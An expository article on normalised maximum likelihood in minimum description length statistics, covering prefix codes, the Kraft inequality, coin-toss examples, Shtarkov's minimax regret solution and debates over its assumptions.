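# Normalised maximum likelihood: turning the best fit of a model class into a code length

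## Code lengths, probabilities and model classes

Normalised maximum likelihood (NML) scores statistical models by how well they compress data. It turns a whole family of probability distributions, such as all coins with a fixed bias, into a single code for the data. The family's score is the length of the coded data in bits, and lower is better. NML belongs to the minimum description length (MDL) approach to statistics, in which the best explanation of a data set is the one that permits the shortest complete description of it. Statisticians use such scores mainly for model selection, which means using the data to choose between families.

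That choice is hard because a richer family nearly always fits better. Grünwald gives the standard example in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. A polynomial of degree at most n − 1 can pass exactly through any n points with distinct horizontal positions. Minimising the error therefore produces a curve that fits the noise in the measurements and predicts new points badly, which statisticians call overfitting. MDL addresses this by measuring the length of a description from which someone who has never seen the data could rebuild them exactly. Any detail the description takes from the data adds to that length.

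Rissanen (1978) founded the approach in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*. He looked for the model that minimised the number of digits needed to write down an observed time series, and used this one criterion to choose both the model's structure and its parameter values. His first codes had two parts, a description of one distribution followed by the data encoded using that distribution. Chris Wallace and David Boulton had published a closely related method, minimum message length, ten years earlier, though Rissanen drew more on Andrey Kolmogorov's work on complexity and Hirotugu Akaike's on model selection.

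The distribution at the centre of NML came from data compression. *Universal Sequential Coding of Single Messages* (Shtar'kov, 1987, usually spelled Shtarkov) defined the excess length of a code on each message and gave a coding method that bounds this excess uniformly over all messages. Nine years later, *Fisher information and stochastic complexity* (Rissanen, 1996) connected this work to the older two-part codes by removing a redundancy from them and showing that a code based on maximum likelihood leads to the same length. Grünwald thinks the delay in making this connection held back the theory's account of what makes a family of distributions complex. *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling* (Barron, Rissanen and Yu, 1998) was the first summary of the combined theory.

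### Prefix codes and the Kraft inequality

A code assigns each possible message a codeword, which is a string of zeros and ones. For example, four messages a, b, c and d could have the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, a set from a lecture by Roos in *Information-Theoretic Modeling*. This is a prefix code because no codeword is the beginning of another. A receiver reading from left to right can therefore identify each message as soon as its last digit arrives, without commas between codewords. The string 1001110 splits into 10, 0, 111 and 0, which decode to b, a, d and a.

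Distinct codewords alone do not guarantee this. With 0, 10 and 01 for three messages, the string 010 could mean the first message and then the second, or the third and then the first. Some codes lack the prefix property but can still be decoded. With 0, 01, 011 and 0111, for example, the receiver waits to see whether the next digit is a zero. MDL can ignore such codes because it uses only the lengths, and for every such code there is a prefix code with exactly the same lengths.

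Short codewords are scarce. Once a has the codeword 0, no other message can have a codeword that starts with 0, and half of all strings are gone. The Kraft inequality makes the scarcity exact. If $L(x)$ is the length of the codeword for message $x$, then

$$\sum_x 2^{-L(x)} \le 1,$$

where the sum runs over all possible messages. The four codewords above give 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so they use up the whole budget. Three codewords of lengths 1, 1 and 2 would need a budget of 5/4, and no decodable code has those lengths.

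The proof in *Kraft's and McMillan's Inequalities*, a set of lecture notes, repeatedly halves the interval from 0 to 1. Each digit of a codeword selects half of the remaining interval, 0 for the left half and 1 for the right. The codeword 0 then leads to the interval from 0 to 1/2, 10 to the interval from 1/2 to 3/4, and 110 and 111 to the last two eighths. A codeword of length $L$ leads to an interval of width $2^{-L}$. Two of these intervals overlap only if one codeword begins with the other, so in a prefix code they are all separate and their widths cannot add up to more than 1. Conversely, given whole-number lengths that satisfy the inequality, one can construct a prefix code by laying intervals of the corresponding widths side by side, widest first, and reading off the codewords.

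### From codes to probabilities and back

For any prefix code, the numbers $q(x) = 2^{-L(x)}$ are never negative and add up to at most 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Barron and colleagues describe this distribution as a random walk in which a fair coin toss picks each digit, and $q(x)$ is the chance that the tosses spell out the codeword for $x$. If the total is less than 1, Grünwald calls the distribution "defective", and one can think of the missing probability as assigned to an outcome that never happens.

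In the other direction, a distribution $p$ gives each message $x$ the length $-\log_2 p(x)$, rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up makes $2^{-L(x)}$ at most $p(x)$, so the Kraft sum is at most 1 and a prefix code with these lengths exists. Suppose four messages have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their values of $-\log_2 p$ are 1.32, 1.74, 2.32 and 3.32, which round up to 2, 2, 3 and 4, and the interval construction gives the codewords 00, 01, 100 and 1010.

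This code averages 2.4 bits per message, although plain two-digit labels would take only 2 and the unrounded lengths average 1.85. Rounding can add almost a full bit per message. In MDL, however, one message is an entire data set, so rounding adds less than one bit in total. For example, coding 10,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten takes at least 10,000 bits if each toss is coded separately, since no codeword is shorter than one digit. A single code for the whole sequence averages about 4,690 bits, including rounding.

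MDL therefore drops the requirement that code lengths be whole numbers. Any function $L$ that satisfies the Kraft inequality counts as a code length, and $-\log_2 p(x)$ is the code length of the data $x$ under the distribution $p$, even if nobody builds the code. Natural logarithms give the same lengths in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

If the data come from $p$, the code lengths $-\log_2 p(x)$ have the smallest possible average. On a single data set, the probability that any given rival code saves $k$ bits or more is at most $2^{-k}$. Let $q$ be the rival's distribution. Wherever the rival saves at least $k$ bits, $p(x)$ is at most $2^{-k} q(x)$, and summing over all such data sets gives a probability of at most $2^{-k}$. The chance of saving 20 bits or more is therefore less than one in a million.

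The bound applies only to a rival code chosen before the data were seen. As Grünwald notes, anyone who has already seen the data can compress them by giving the observed data set the codeword 1 and leaving all others without a codeword. A code length is evidence of regularity only because the code also had to assign codewords to data sets that did not occur. Using code length as evidence does not require believing that $p$ generated the data. A code designed for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 compresses any sequence with about nine heads in ten, whatever produced it.

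### Continuous measurements

Lengths, temperatures and reaction times take values on a continuous scale, where a distribution has a density and every exact value has probability zero. The correspondence survives because, as Grünwald (2007), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, points out, people always truncate real numbers to some finite precision. If an instrument reports values in steps of width $\delta$, the probability of a reading near $x$ is about $p(x)\,\delta$, as long as the density $p$ changes little over one step. For $n$ readings the code length is then about

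$$-\log_2 p(x_1, \ldots, x_n) + n \log_2 \frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The second term depends only on the instrument, so it cancels when we compare two distributions on the same readings, and most authors leave it out. The remaining term can be negative, which looks odd for a length. For example, a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1 has density 3.99 at its centre, and minus the logarithm of that is about −2.0 bits. With readings to the nearest 0.01, the omitted term is 6.6 bits, so the full code length for a reading at the centre is 4.6 bits.

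### Model classes and likelihood

A model class is a set of probability distributions for the same data. Barron and colleagues use the term in this sense, but Grünwald, in his book, calls such a set a model and uses "model class" for a collection of models. The distributions in a class usually differ only in the values of one or more parameters, written $\theta$.

The simplest useful case is the Bernoulli class, which contains every coin with a fixed bias. Its one parameter $\theta$, between 0 and 1, is the probability of heads, and the tosses are independent. For a particular sequence $x$ with $h$ heads and $t$ tails, multiplying the probabilities of the single tosses gives

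$$p_\theta(x) = \theta^{h} (1-\theta)^{t}.$$

For a fixed bias $\theta$, this expression is a probability distribution over sequences; statisticians call it the likelihood of $\theta$ when the sequence is fixed and $\theta$ varies. The value of $\theta$ that maximises the likelihood is the maximum likelihood estimate, $\hat\theta(x)$. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives $h/\theta = t/(1-\theta)$, and hence $\hat\theta(x) = h/(h+t)$, the observed proportion of heads. The likelihood at that point, $p_{\hat\theta(x)}(x)$, is the maximised likelihood. If all the tosses are heads, the estimate and the maximised likelihood are both 1.

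Here is how four members of the class fare on one sequence of ten tosses with seven heads and three tails:

| Probability of heads | Likelihood | Minus its base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0000066 | 17.22 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 10.00 bits |
| 0.7 | 0.00222 | 8.81 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.00048 | 11.03 bits |

The fair coin needs ten bits for ten tosses, so it achieves no compression. The coin with bias 0.7 fits best. These figures are for the tosses in their exact order. The probability of seven heads in any order is 120 times that of the exact sequence, so scoring one class on the sequence and another on the head count would introduce a spurious difference of 6.9 bits. A comparison makes sense only if every class assigns probabilities to the same set of possible data sets.

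### One number for each class

Suppose someone doubts that the tosses are independent and proposes a rival class, the first-order Markov chains, in which the probability of heads depends on the previous toss. This class has two parameters, the probability of heads after a head and the probability of heads after a tail. Each coin and each chain provides a code length for the data, but deciding whether dependence between tosses is worth including means comparing the two classes. Comparing the best-fitting member of each will not settle it. If both classes take the first toss as given, every coin is also a Markov chain with equal parameters, so the best chain fits any data at least as well as the best coin.

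MDL needs one number of bits for each class, from a code that was in place before the data. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, put the basic step as follows: associate each class with a single distribution $\bar p$, a universal distribution for that class, and use $-\log_2 \bar p(x)$ as the code length of the data. The distribution should give high probability to any data set that some member of the class fits well, and it need not itself be a member. (In Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction "universal distribution" means something else, a distribution built from the programs of a universal computer.)

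The selected class is the one with the shortest code length. A full description also has to name that class, which adds a few bits. With a handful of candidates, each name can be given the same number of bits, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If one class's code length is 10 bits shorter than another's, its universal distribution gives the data 1,024 times the probability that the other's does.

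This leaves open which universal distribution to use. Scoring each class by its best-fitting member would give the Bernoulli class 8.81 bits on the ten tosses above, but no code assigns such lengths to all possible sequences, because their maximised likelihoods add up to more than 1.

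## Why the maximised likelihood is not a code length

Two tosses of a coin are enough to show the failure. Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and score each of the four possible sequences by the coin that fits it best:

| Tosses | Best-fitting probability of heads | Maximised likelihood | Implied length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 01 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
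| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

The maximised likelihoods add up to 5/2, while the Kraft inequality allows a total of at most 1. The strings 00 and 11 would both have length zero, meaning an empty codeword, so the sender would transmit nothing for either and the receiver could not tell them apart. Even one empty codeword would take up the full total of 1 and rule out any other codeword, because every string begins with the empty string.

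The total grows with the number of tosses. With three tosses, 000 and 111 again have a maximised likelihood of 1 and each of the six mixed sequences has 4/27, so the total is 78/27, or about 2.89. Roos gives 3.22 for four tosses and 13.21 for a hundred.

Coins that always land the same way produce the empty codewords, but excluding them does not solve the problem. One of Grünwald's examples is a class of only nine coins, with biases 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. If we use the best-fitting coin for each sequence of two tosses, 00 and 11 each get a probability of 0.81 and the two mixed sequences each get 0.25. These add up to 2.12, which is still above the maximum of 1 for a code.

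### The general proof

Take any model class and pick one of its members, $p_0$. On every data set the maximised likelihood is at least $p_0(x)$, because $p_0$ is one of the candidates for the maximum. Summing over all possible data sets gives

$$\sum_x \max_\theta p_\theta(x) \;\ge\; \sum_x p_0(x) = 1.$$

The two sides can be equal only if no other member $q$ gives any data set a higher probability than $p_0$ does. But then $q$ cannot give any data set a lower probability either, since the probabilities of both add up to 1, so $q$ and $p_0$ are the same distribution. The total is therefore 1 when all members of the class coincide, and larger otherwise.

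For a class with just two members, $p$ and $q$, the excess has a simple form:

$$\sum_x \max\{p(x), q(x)\} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|.$$

Suppose a model class contains a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. For a single toss, the maximised likelihood is 0.6 for heads and 0.5 for tails. These sum to 1.1, so two slightly different distributions are enough to violate Kraft's inequality, which requires a total of at most 1. Any code must therefore be longer, on at least one data set, than the code of the member that fits that data set best.

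For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. Suzuki, Fukuzawa and Yamanishi (2024), in *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models*, note that the maximised likelihood also violates this version of the inequality.

### What the receiver does not know

Grünwald explains the failure with a sender and a receiver who agree on a code, then separate before the sender observes the data. Suppose they have agreed on a set of codebooks, one for each bias of the coin, and the sender uses whichever gives the shortest codeword. The receiver gets a string of digits without the name of the codebook. The right codebook depends on the proportion of heads, which the receiver can learn only by decoding the string.

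The receiver cannot in general identify the codebook by decoding the string with each one and keeping only results whose proportion of heads matches the codebook's bias, because more than one result can pass this check. For ten tosses, swapping heads and tails throughout the codebook for bias 0.7 gives a codebook for bias 0.3. A nine-digit codeword that stands for a sequence with seven heads in the first codebook stands for the swapped sequence, with three heads, in the second, and both results pass. A different pair of codebooks might avoid this clash, but no set of codebooks can avoid every clash, because the maximised likelihoods of all sequences of ten tosses add up to 4.66. The sender can transmit the bias first, but those digits then count towards the length.

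Suzuki and colleagues describe minus the logarithm of the maximised likelihood as the length we would need if we knew the best distribution in advance. Rissanen and Roos, in *Conditional NML Universal Models*, treat it as an "ideal target" that no code attains. Roos describes coding as a game in which a player first commits to a distribution and nature then chooses the data. Scoring by the maximised likelihood lets the player choose after seeing the data. This is like giving the observed data set the codeword 1, except that the player can choose only from the distributions in the class. How much the player gains by choosing second depends on how varied those distributions are.

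### Overfitting by the raw score

That gain distorts any comparison between classes. A class that contains another, as the Markov chains contain the coins, always fits at least as well. Grünwald and Roos observe that the raw score therefore selects the largest of a set of nested classes, except on very special data.

For the tosses 1101110101, with the first taken as given, the best coin for the other nine has bias 2/3 and needs 8.26 bits. We again compare it with a first-order Markov chain. In these data a head is followed by a head three times and by a tail three times, while a tail is followed by a head all three times. The best chain therefore uses probabilities of 1/2 and 1, and needs only 6 bits. It needs 2.26 fewer bits than the coin because no two tails happened to be adjacent. This is weak evidence of dependence between tosses, since 35 of the 84 ways to place three tails among the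 last nine tosses have no two adjacent.

Longer memories make the problem worse. In a chain of order $k$, the probability of heads depends on the previous $k$ tosses, so the chain has $2^k$ parameters. Grünwald also lets each chain specify its first $k$ tosses. If the order is unrestricted, the raw score typically selects a chain of order $n-1$ that specifies the first $n-1$ tosses as they occurred and gives the last one probability 1. For ten tosses, this is a chain of order nine with 512 parameters, of which the data determine one. Its score is 0 bits, but unless all ten tosses are alike, the data do not constrain its prediction for the eleventh at all.

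The extreme case is a class that contains, for every possible data set, a distribution that gives that data set probability 1. Grünwald and Roos use it to show that a large enough class fits everything perfectly. Its raw score is always 0 bits, so no other class can score lower, although it expresses no regularity. For ten coin tosses, each of the 1,024 possible sequences has a maximised likelihood of 1, so the maximised likelihoods add up to 1,024. Specifying which member fits best also specifies which sequence occurred, and this takes ten bits if all members get names of equal length.

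### Does a score have to be a code length?

A statistician could agree that the examples show the raw likelihood needs a correction, but object that the correction need not produce a code length. Likelihood ratio tests, for instance, add a constant chosen to give the desired error rates. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), in its simplest form, adds the number of parameters to minus the natural logarithm of the maximised likelihood. For the Bernoulli class, which has one parameter, this is the same as dividing every maximised likelihood by $e$, about 2.72. The total over all sequences is then 0.92 for two tosses, 1.06 for three and 4.86 for a hundred. AIC is a standard method even though it is not a code length from three tosses onwards, where the total exceeds 1.

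Grünwald and Roos concede that, although a total of 1 clearly makes overfitting less likely than the raw likelihood does, it is not yet clear that this is a clever way to avoid overfitting, and they offer four further reasons for using it. The ranking would be the same if the values for every class added up to 7 instead of 1. It depends on every class having the same total to spread over the possible data sets, so that a class that assigns higher values to some must assign lower values to others. The class that fits every sequence perfectly loses its advantage because it has to divide a total of 1 among 1,024 sequences.

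Their first reason is that choosing the best score means choosing the shortest description of the data only if the total is at most 1. (A total below 1 also gives a code, but that code could be shorter on every data set.) This follows logically, but it will persuade only someone who already wants the shortest description. Grünwald similarly claims only that coding justifies the use of NML "to some extent" for those who accept the basic ideas of MDL as first principles.

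The argument from prediction asks for less agreement at the start. Suppose a forecaster states a probability for each toss before it happens, and then loses minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Multiplying the successive probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence, so the summed loss equals a code length:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}) = -\log_2 p(x_1, \ldots, x_n).$$

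Any rule for forecasting each toss from the earlier ones defines a distribution over whole sequences, with probabilities that sum to exactly 1. The maximised likelihoods sum to more than 1, so no forecaster can match them on every sequence. For example, to lose 0 bits on both 00 and 11, a forecaster would have to be certain of both tails and heads on the first toss. The best-fitting coin seems to manage this only because we choose it after the last toss. Grünwald calls sequential prediction "honest" because it never tests a forecast on data used to make it.

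Someone with no interest in codes can accept this argument, but it depends on the logarithmic loss. Grünwald and Roos defend that loss on the ground that it is essentially the only one that both depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome and rewards forecasters for stating their real beliefs. A user who cares about squared errors or the number of wrong guesses has less reason to insist on a total of 1.

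The summed loss also includes the earliest forecasts, made from almost no data, whereas many users want to select a class and then predict the next observation. AIC tends to be better for this. Grünwald and Roos compare it with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), whose penalty for each parameter is half the natural logarithm of the sample size. When the number of classes is finite, predictions after selection by AIC approach the best possible ones faster than those after selection by BIC, by a factor of order $\log n$. The classical MDL scores, including NML, behave like BIC in large samples. A score whose total is well above 1 can therefore still be better for predicting the next observation.

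Of the four reasons for requiring a total of 1, agreement with Bayesian methods is the weakest as an independent reason. A Bayesian represents a class by a weighted average of its members, and an average of distributions is itself a distribution, so Bayesian model comparison already meets the requirement. With equal weight on all biases, for example, the sequences 00, 01, 10 and 11 get probabilities 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Grünwald and Roos count it in favour of the requirement that these "time-tested" methods meet it. That reassures people who trust Bayesian methods but gives others little reason to accept the requirement. Grünwald and Roos also note that the usual Bayesian explanation of why such averages resist overfitting doesn't use the fact that they are averages. It relies on the fixed total, which is the requirement in question.

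The last reason is that the resulting methods have good statistical properties, such as consistency. If one of the candidate classes contains the distribution that generates the data, then with probability 1 a consistent method selects the smallest such class in all large enough samples. Grünwald and Roos report that consistency holds very widely for a finite list of classes. But consistency does not require a total of 1. BIC is also consistent, and for a hundred tosses it divides the maximised likelihoods of the Bernoulli class by 10, which leaves a total of 1.32.

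Even a valid code length does not always guarantee consistency. Grünwald and Roos report that estimating a distribution by maximising a weighted likelihood is consistent if a modified complexity, in which the likelihoods are weakened by an exponent below 1, grows more slowly than the sample size. They call it ironic that slow growth does not suffice when the exponent equals 1, the case that gives the ordinary complexity and would suit MDL best.

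Another guarantee depends directly on the total. Suppose the data come from a known distribution $p_0$, such as the fair coin, and we reject $p_0$ in favour of a class whenever the class's score is at least $k$ bits shorter than the code length under $p_0$. If the scores are negative logarithms of values that sum to $C$, the probability of a false rejection is at most $C \cdot 2^{-k}$, by the earlier argument about rival codes. When $C = 1$, this is the earlier bound of $2^{-k}$.

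The raw likelihood breaks that bound. If we toss a fair coin twice, the raw score is two bits shorter than the fair coin's whenever the tosses agree, which happens half the time, while a real code can achieve that lead with probability at most 1/4. For a hundred tosses, the raw score's bound is 13.21 times as high as a code's. If the total is at most 1, the chance of rejecting a true distribution because of a ten-bit lead is less than one in a thousand, however rich the class is. The requirement is therefore useful even to a sceptic who doesn't want to compress anything. But the guarantee covers only the rejection of a single distribution. If the hypothesis being tested is itself a class, such as all normal distributions with mean zero, Grünwald and Roos warn that the bound generally fails for some of its members when both classes use standard universal distributions.

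These arguments still leave a choice of distribution, because many distributions sum to 1. The fair coin, for example, meets this requirement as a representative of the Bernoulli class, but a code based on it uses ten bits for ten heads in a row, a sequence to which another member of the class gives probability 1.

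## The distribution with the smallest worst-case excess

The regret of a code on a data set is the number of bits it uses beyond minus the logarithm of the maximised likelihood. For the fair coin on ten heads in a row, it is ten bits. If $m(x)$ stands for the maximised likelihood of the data $x$, the regret of a distribution $q$ is

$$-\log_2 q(x) - \bigl(-\log_2 m(x)\bigr) = \log_2 \frac{m(x)}{q(x)}.$$

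The fair coin's regret is 1.19 bits on a sequence with seven heads and three tails, and 0 on one with five of each, because no other coin fits that sequence better. Regret can also be negative. A distribution that assigns probability 1 to the two-toss sequence 01 codes it in 0 bits, while the best coin needs 2, so the regret is −2 bits. But that distribution assigns probability 0 to 00, 10 and 11, so its regret on those sequences is infinite.

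Minimising the worst-case regret, rather than the worst-case code length, makes the code depend on the model class. A code with low regret on every data set must be short on those that some member of the class fits well. Minimising the worst-case code length for $n$ coin tosses would give the uniform distribution, which uses $n$ bits on every sequence, whatever the model class. No distribution can do better, because each gives at least one of the $2^n$ sequences a probability of $2^{-n}$ or less, and so a code length of at least $n$ bits.

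### The minimax problem and its solution

Shtarkov looked for the distribution whose largest regret is as small as possible:

$$\min_q \, \max_x \, \log_2 \frac{m(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The minimum is over all distributions $q$ on the possible data sets, including distributions outside the model class, and the maximum is over all possible data sets. In this minimax problem, we choose $q$ before seeing the data and judge it by the data set on which its excess is largest.

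For two tosses, the fair coin's worst regret is 2 bits, on 00 and 11. We can lower this by moving probability from the mixed sequences to the constant ones:

| Distribution | Probability of 00 and of 11 | Probability of 01 and of 10 | Regret on 00 and 11 | Regret on 01 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin (uniform) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Equal-weight average of all coins | 0.333 | 0.167 | 1.58 bits | 0.58 bits |
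| NML | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.32 bits | 1.32 bits |
| A further shift | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.15 bits | 2.32 bits |

At 0.4 and 0.1 all four regrets are equal. Moving any more probability away from the mixed sequences would make them the new worst case. The regrets are equal only when $q(x)$ is the same fraction of $m(x)$ on every data set. The maximised likelihoods add up to 5/2 here and the probabilities $q(x)$ must add up to 1, so that fraction is 2/5 and the common regret is $\log_2 2.5$, or 1.32 bits.

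The same recipe works for any class with a finite normaliser $C$, the sum of the maximised likelihoods over all possible data sets. Dividing by it gives the NML distribution:

$$p_{\text{NML}}(x) = \frac{m(x)}{C}, \qquad C = \sum_y m(y).$$

These probabilities add up to 1. The regret is $\log_2 \bigl( m(x) / p_{\text{NML}}(x) \bigr) = \log_2 C$ for every data set.

To prove that no other distribution does as well, let $q$ be any distribution that differs from $p_{\text{NML}}$. If $q$ gave every data set at least as much probability as $p_{\text{NML}}$ does, it would have to give at least one of them more, and its total would exceed 1. So there is a data set $x^*$ with $q(x^*) < p_{\text{NML}}(x^*)$. On that data set

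$$\log_2 \frac{m(x^*)}{q(x^*)} > \log_2 \frac{m(x^*)}{p_{\text{NML}}(x^*)} = \log_2 C.$$

The worst-case regret of $q$ is therefore larger than $\log_2 C$. Since $q$ was any distribution other than $p_{\text{NML}}$, this proves that the NML distribution is the unique optimum. The argument also covers continuous data and codes whose Kraft sum is less than 1. Barron and colleagues give essentially this proof.

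Watanabe, Roos and Myllymäki, in *Achievability of Asymptotic Minimax Regret in Online and Batch Prediction*, point out that shortening the NML code for one sequence must lengthen it for at least one other. In the two-toss case, saving one bit on 00 means doubling its probability to 0.8. The other three sequences then share 0.2 instead of 0.6, and if they shrink in proportion, the code for each grows by 1.58 bits.

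The NML code length of a data set is the length implied by the best fit plus a constant for the class:

$$-\log_2 p_{\text{NML}}(x) = -\log_2 m(x) + \log_2 C.$$

The constant $\log_2 C$ is the complexity of the class. For ten tosses $C$ is 4.66, so the complexity of the Bernoulli class is 2.22 bits. A sequence with seven heads therefore takes 11.03 bits, compared with 8.81 under the best-fitting coin. Any sequence of ten tosses takes 10 bits under the fair coin. Seven heads therefore do not justify replacing the fair coin with the class of all coins, but eight heads do, because the code length of the class is then 9.44 bits.

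Sender and receiver agree on one codebook for the whole class, so the sender no longer has to specify which codebook was used. Roos (2004), in *MDL Regression and Denoising*, explains that a code that first names the best-fitting parameter and then uses the corresponding member of the class wastes codewords, because it reserves some for data that a different parameter would fit better. The NML code avoids this waste, so $\log_2 C$ is not the number of bits needed to name the parameter. For ten tosses, naming one of the eleven possible proportions of heads with equal-length names takes 3.46 bits, while $\log_2 C$ is 2.22 bits.

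### When no code has a bounded regret

The solution exists only if $C$ is finite. Suppose some distribution $q$ has regret of at most $K$ bits on every data set. Then $m(x) \le 2^K q(x)$ for every $x$, and summing over all data sets gives $C \le 2^K$. So if $C$ is infinite, every code has infinite worst-case regret, and the minimax criterion cannot be used to choose between them.

With a finite number of possible data sets this cannot happen, because each maximised likelihood is at most 1. But suppose someone tosses a coin until the first head appears. If that takes $k$ tosses, the likelihood is $\theta(1-\theta)^{k-1}$, which is largest at $\theta = 1/k$. The maximised likelihood is

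$$m(k) = \frac{1}{k}\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{k-1} \ge \frac{1}{e\,k},$$

and the sum of $1/k$ over all whole numbers grows without limit. For any code, and any number of bits one cares to name, there is some waiting time on which the regret exceeds that number.

The same failure affects some of the most widely used classes for continuous data, including normal distributions with an unknown mean. In *NML, Bayes and true distributions*, Grünwald and Navarro (2009) defend NML against other criticisms but accept that this one is serious and rules out the simple form of the method for many practical tasks.

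### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes nothing about how the data were generated. Suppose someone writes down 0101010101 by hand. The NML code for the Bernoulli class still has a regret of exactly 2.22 bits, as it does on any sequence of ten tosses. Its code length is 12.22 bits, longer than the 10 bits needed to write the sequence out, because no coin with a fixed bias can model the alternation. The theorem guarantees only that the code length is close to that of the best member of the class, which may fit badly. For the same reason, low regret doesn't make a class good. A class with a single member has zero regret on every sequence, since that member is always the best fit. We therefore compare classes by total code length and use regret only to choose a code for a given class.

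The proof also requires no prior, a set of weights for how plausible each parameter value was before the data were seen. Grünwald and Navarro therefore describe NML as "agnostic" by design. They contrast it with AIC, whose penalty for each parameter is derived by calculating average prediction loss under the assumption that a true distribution exists and lies in, or arbitrarily close to, the listed classes.

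Karabatsos and Walker disputed the claim that NML does not involve a true distribution. In 2006 they derived the NML criterion from Bayesian decision theory, assuming an unknown true distribution, and they concluded that the claim was meaningless. Their derivation uses a special prior over all distributions, which makes the maximum likelihood estimate the best choice within each class, and a loss that includes a penalty for the class, which they set equal to the logarithm of $C$. Grünwald and Navarro wrote in reply to them.

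Grünwald and Navarro reply that this penalty has no justification within the derivation. Setting it to the number of parameters would give AIC, and setting it to zero for a favourite class and infinity for all others would always select that class. They add that a derivation that assumes a true distribution does not invalidate one that needs none. They are right about the logic, since Shtarkov's argument involves only sums over possible data sets. But its guarantee therefore covers only the data already in hand. Using the selected class to predict new observations requires some connection between past and future, and they acknowledge that no method works if the source can change arbitrarily after the last observation.

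The theorem assumes that the sample size is known. The NML distribution for three tosses gives a probability of 31/78, about 0.397, to sequences that begin with two tails, while the one for two tosses gives two tails a probability of 0.4. Someone who codes the tosses as they arrive, without knowing how many there will be, cannot use either distribution.

NML also assumes a fixed set of possible data. Suppose the tosses come out tail, tail, head. The maximised likelihood is 4/27 whether the plan was to toss three times or to toss until the first head. But $C$ is 2.89 under the first plan and infinite under the second, so the same three tosses have an NML code length in one experiment and none in the other. Some statisticians hold that conclusions should depend on the data only through the likelihood of what was observed. NML violates this principle because the code must also assign probability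 to data sets that could have occurred but did not.

The last assumption is the logarithmic loss. Dividing every maximised likelihood by $C$ adds the same amount to every code length only because the logarithm turns division into subtraction. Under this loss, the NML distribution is also the forecasting strategy with the smallest worst-case regret. For two tosses, it gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss, and after a head it gives another head a probability of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. A forecaster who used the coin that best fits the tosses so far would give another head a probability of 1 and suffer an infinite loss if the second toss came up tails.

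Regret can be expressed in money. Suppose a gambler bets on each toss at even odds, dividing all their capital between heads and tails in proportion to the forecast probabilities. After $n$ tosses the capital has been multiplied by $2^n q(x)$. With the NML forecasts for ten tosses, the gambler always ends up with 1/4.66, or 21 per cent, of what they would have had with the best fixed division chosen in hindsight. No other strategy guarantees a higher percentage.

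### Average regret when the data come from any source

Coding theorists often assume that the data come from a source with some distribution $p$, and study the average regret over data from that source. Usually they take $p$ from the model class. Rissanen (2000), in *A generalized minmax bound for universal coding*, dropped this restriction and showed that the NML code minimises the average regret under the worst source outside the class. Rissanen's journal paper of 2001 contains what Grünwald and Navarro consider the best-known derivation of NML in the MDL literature, which they describe as a slight extension of Shtarkov's. Roos writes the result, with the logarithm in nats, as

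$$\min_q \, \max_p \, E_p\!\left[\ln \frac{m(x)}{q(x)}\right] = \ln C,$$

where $E_p$ is the average over data from $p$ and the maximum is over all distributions. Again the NML distribution is the only solution.

The result follows from the earlier theorem because the choice of sources is so wide. The average regret of $q$ under any source cannot exceed its largest regret, and a source that always produces the worst data set for $q$ reaches that value. So the largest average regret of $q$ equals its largest regret, and both problems have the same solution.

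The NML distribution is itself a source that is hard for every code, unlike a source chosen to exploit the weakest point of a particular code. If the data come from $p_{\text{NML}}$, the code based on $p_{\text{NML}}$ has the shortest average length. Its regret is always $\log_2 C$, so every other code has a higher average regret. For two tosses from the NML distribution, the fair coin has a regret of 2 bits with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its average regret is 1.6 bits, compared with 1.32 for the NML code.

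Allowing sources outside the class makes no difference for two tosses. If we pick an always-tails coin with probability 0.3, an always-heads coin with probability 0.3 and a fair coin with probability 0.4, then toss the chosen coin twice, the four possible sequences have exactly their NML probabilities. Every code averages at least 1.32 bits of regret over this random choice of coin and tosses, so it must average at least that much on one of the three coins.

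In other classes the restriction makes the problem easier. In their 1998 survey, Barron and colleagues measure the difference as the average number of extra bits that the NML code needs on data from the closest weighted average of the class's members.

*Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation*, by Barron, Roos and Watanabe, gives a small example. A single observation has three possible values, and the class has three members, with probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (2/7, 3/7, 2/7). Each value has a maximised likelihood of 1/2, so $C$ is 3/2 and the NML distribution gives each value a probability of 1/3. No weighted average of the members equals this distribution, because every member gives the middle value a probability of at least 3/7. If the source must belong to the class, a code based on the third member keeps the average regret to at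 most 0.557 bits. If the source can be any distribution, the smallest possible bound is $\log_2 1.5$, or 0.585 bits.

Rissanen's paper also considers sources that are favourable to the class, meaning those that minimise the average of minus the logarithm of the maximised likelihood. It shows that, for almost all of these, the same bound is essentially still a lower limit on the average regret of any code, so the limit does not arise only from sources chosen to make the regret large.

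### The cost of preparing for the worst case

Critics can still object that a minimax code is too pessimistic. Ordinary coins usually give roughly equal numbers of heads and tails, yet the NML distribution for ten tosses assigns all heads and all tails a combined probability of 0.43. If the coin is fair, the NML code averages 11.46 bits, 1.46 more than the code designed for a fair coin. Someone with good reason to expect a nearly fair coin could use a code that is shorter on average.

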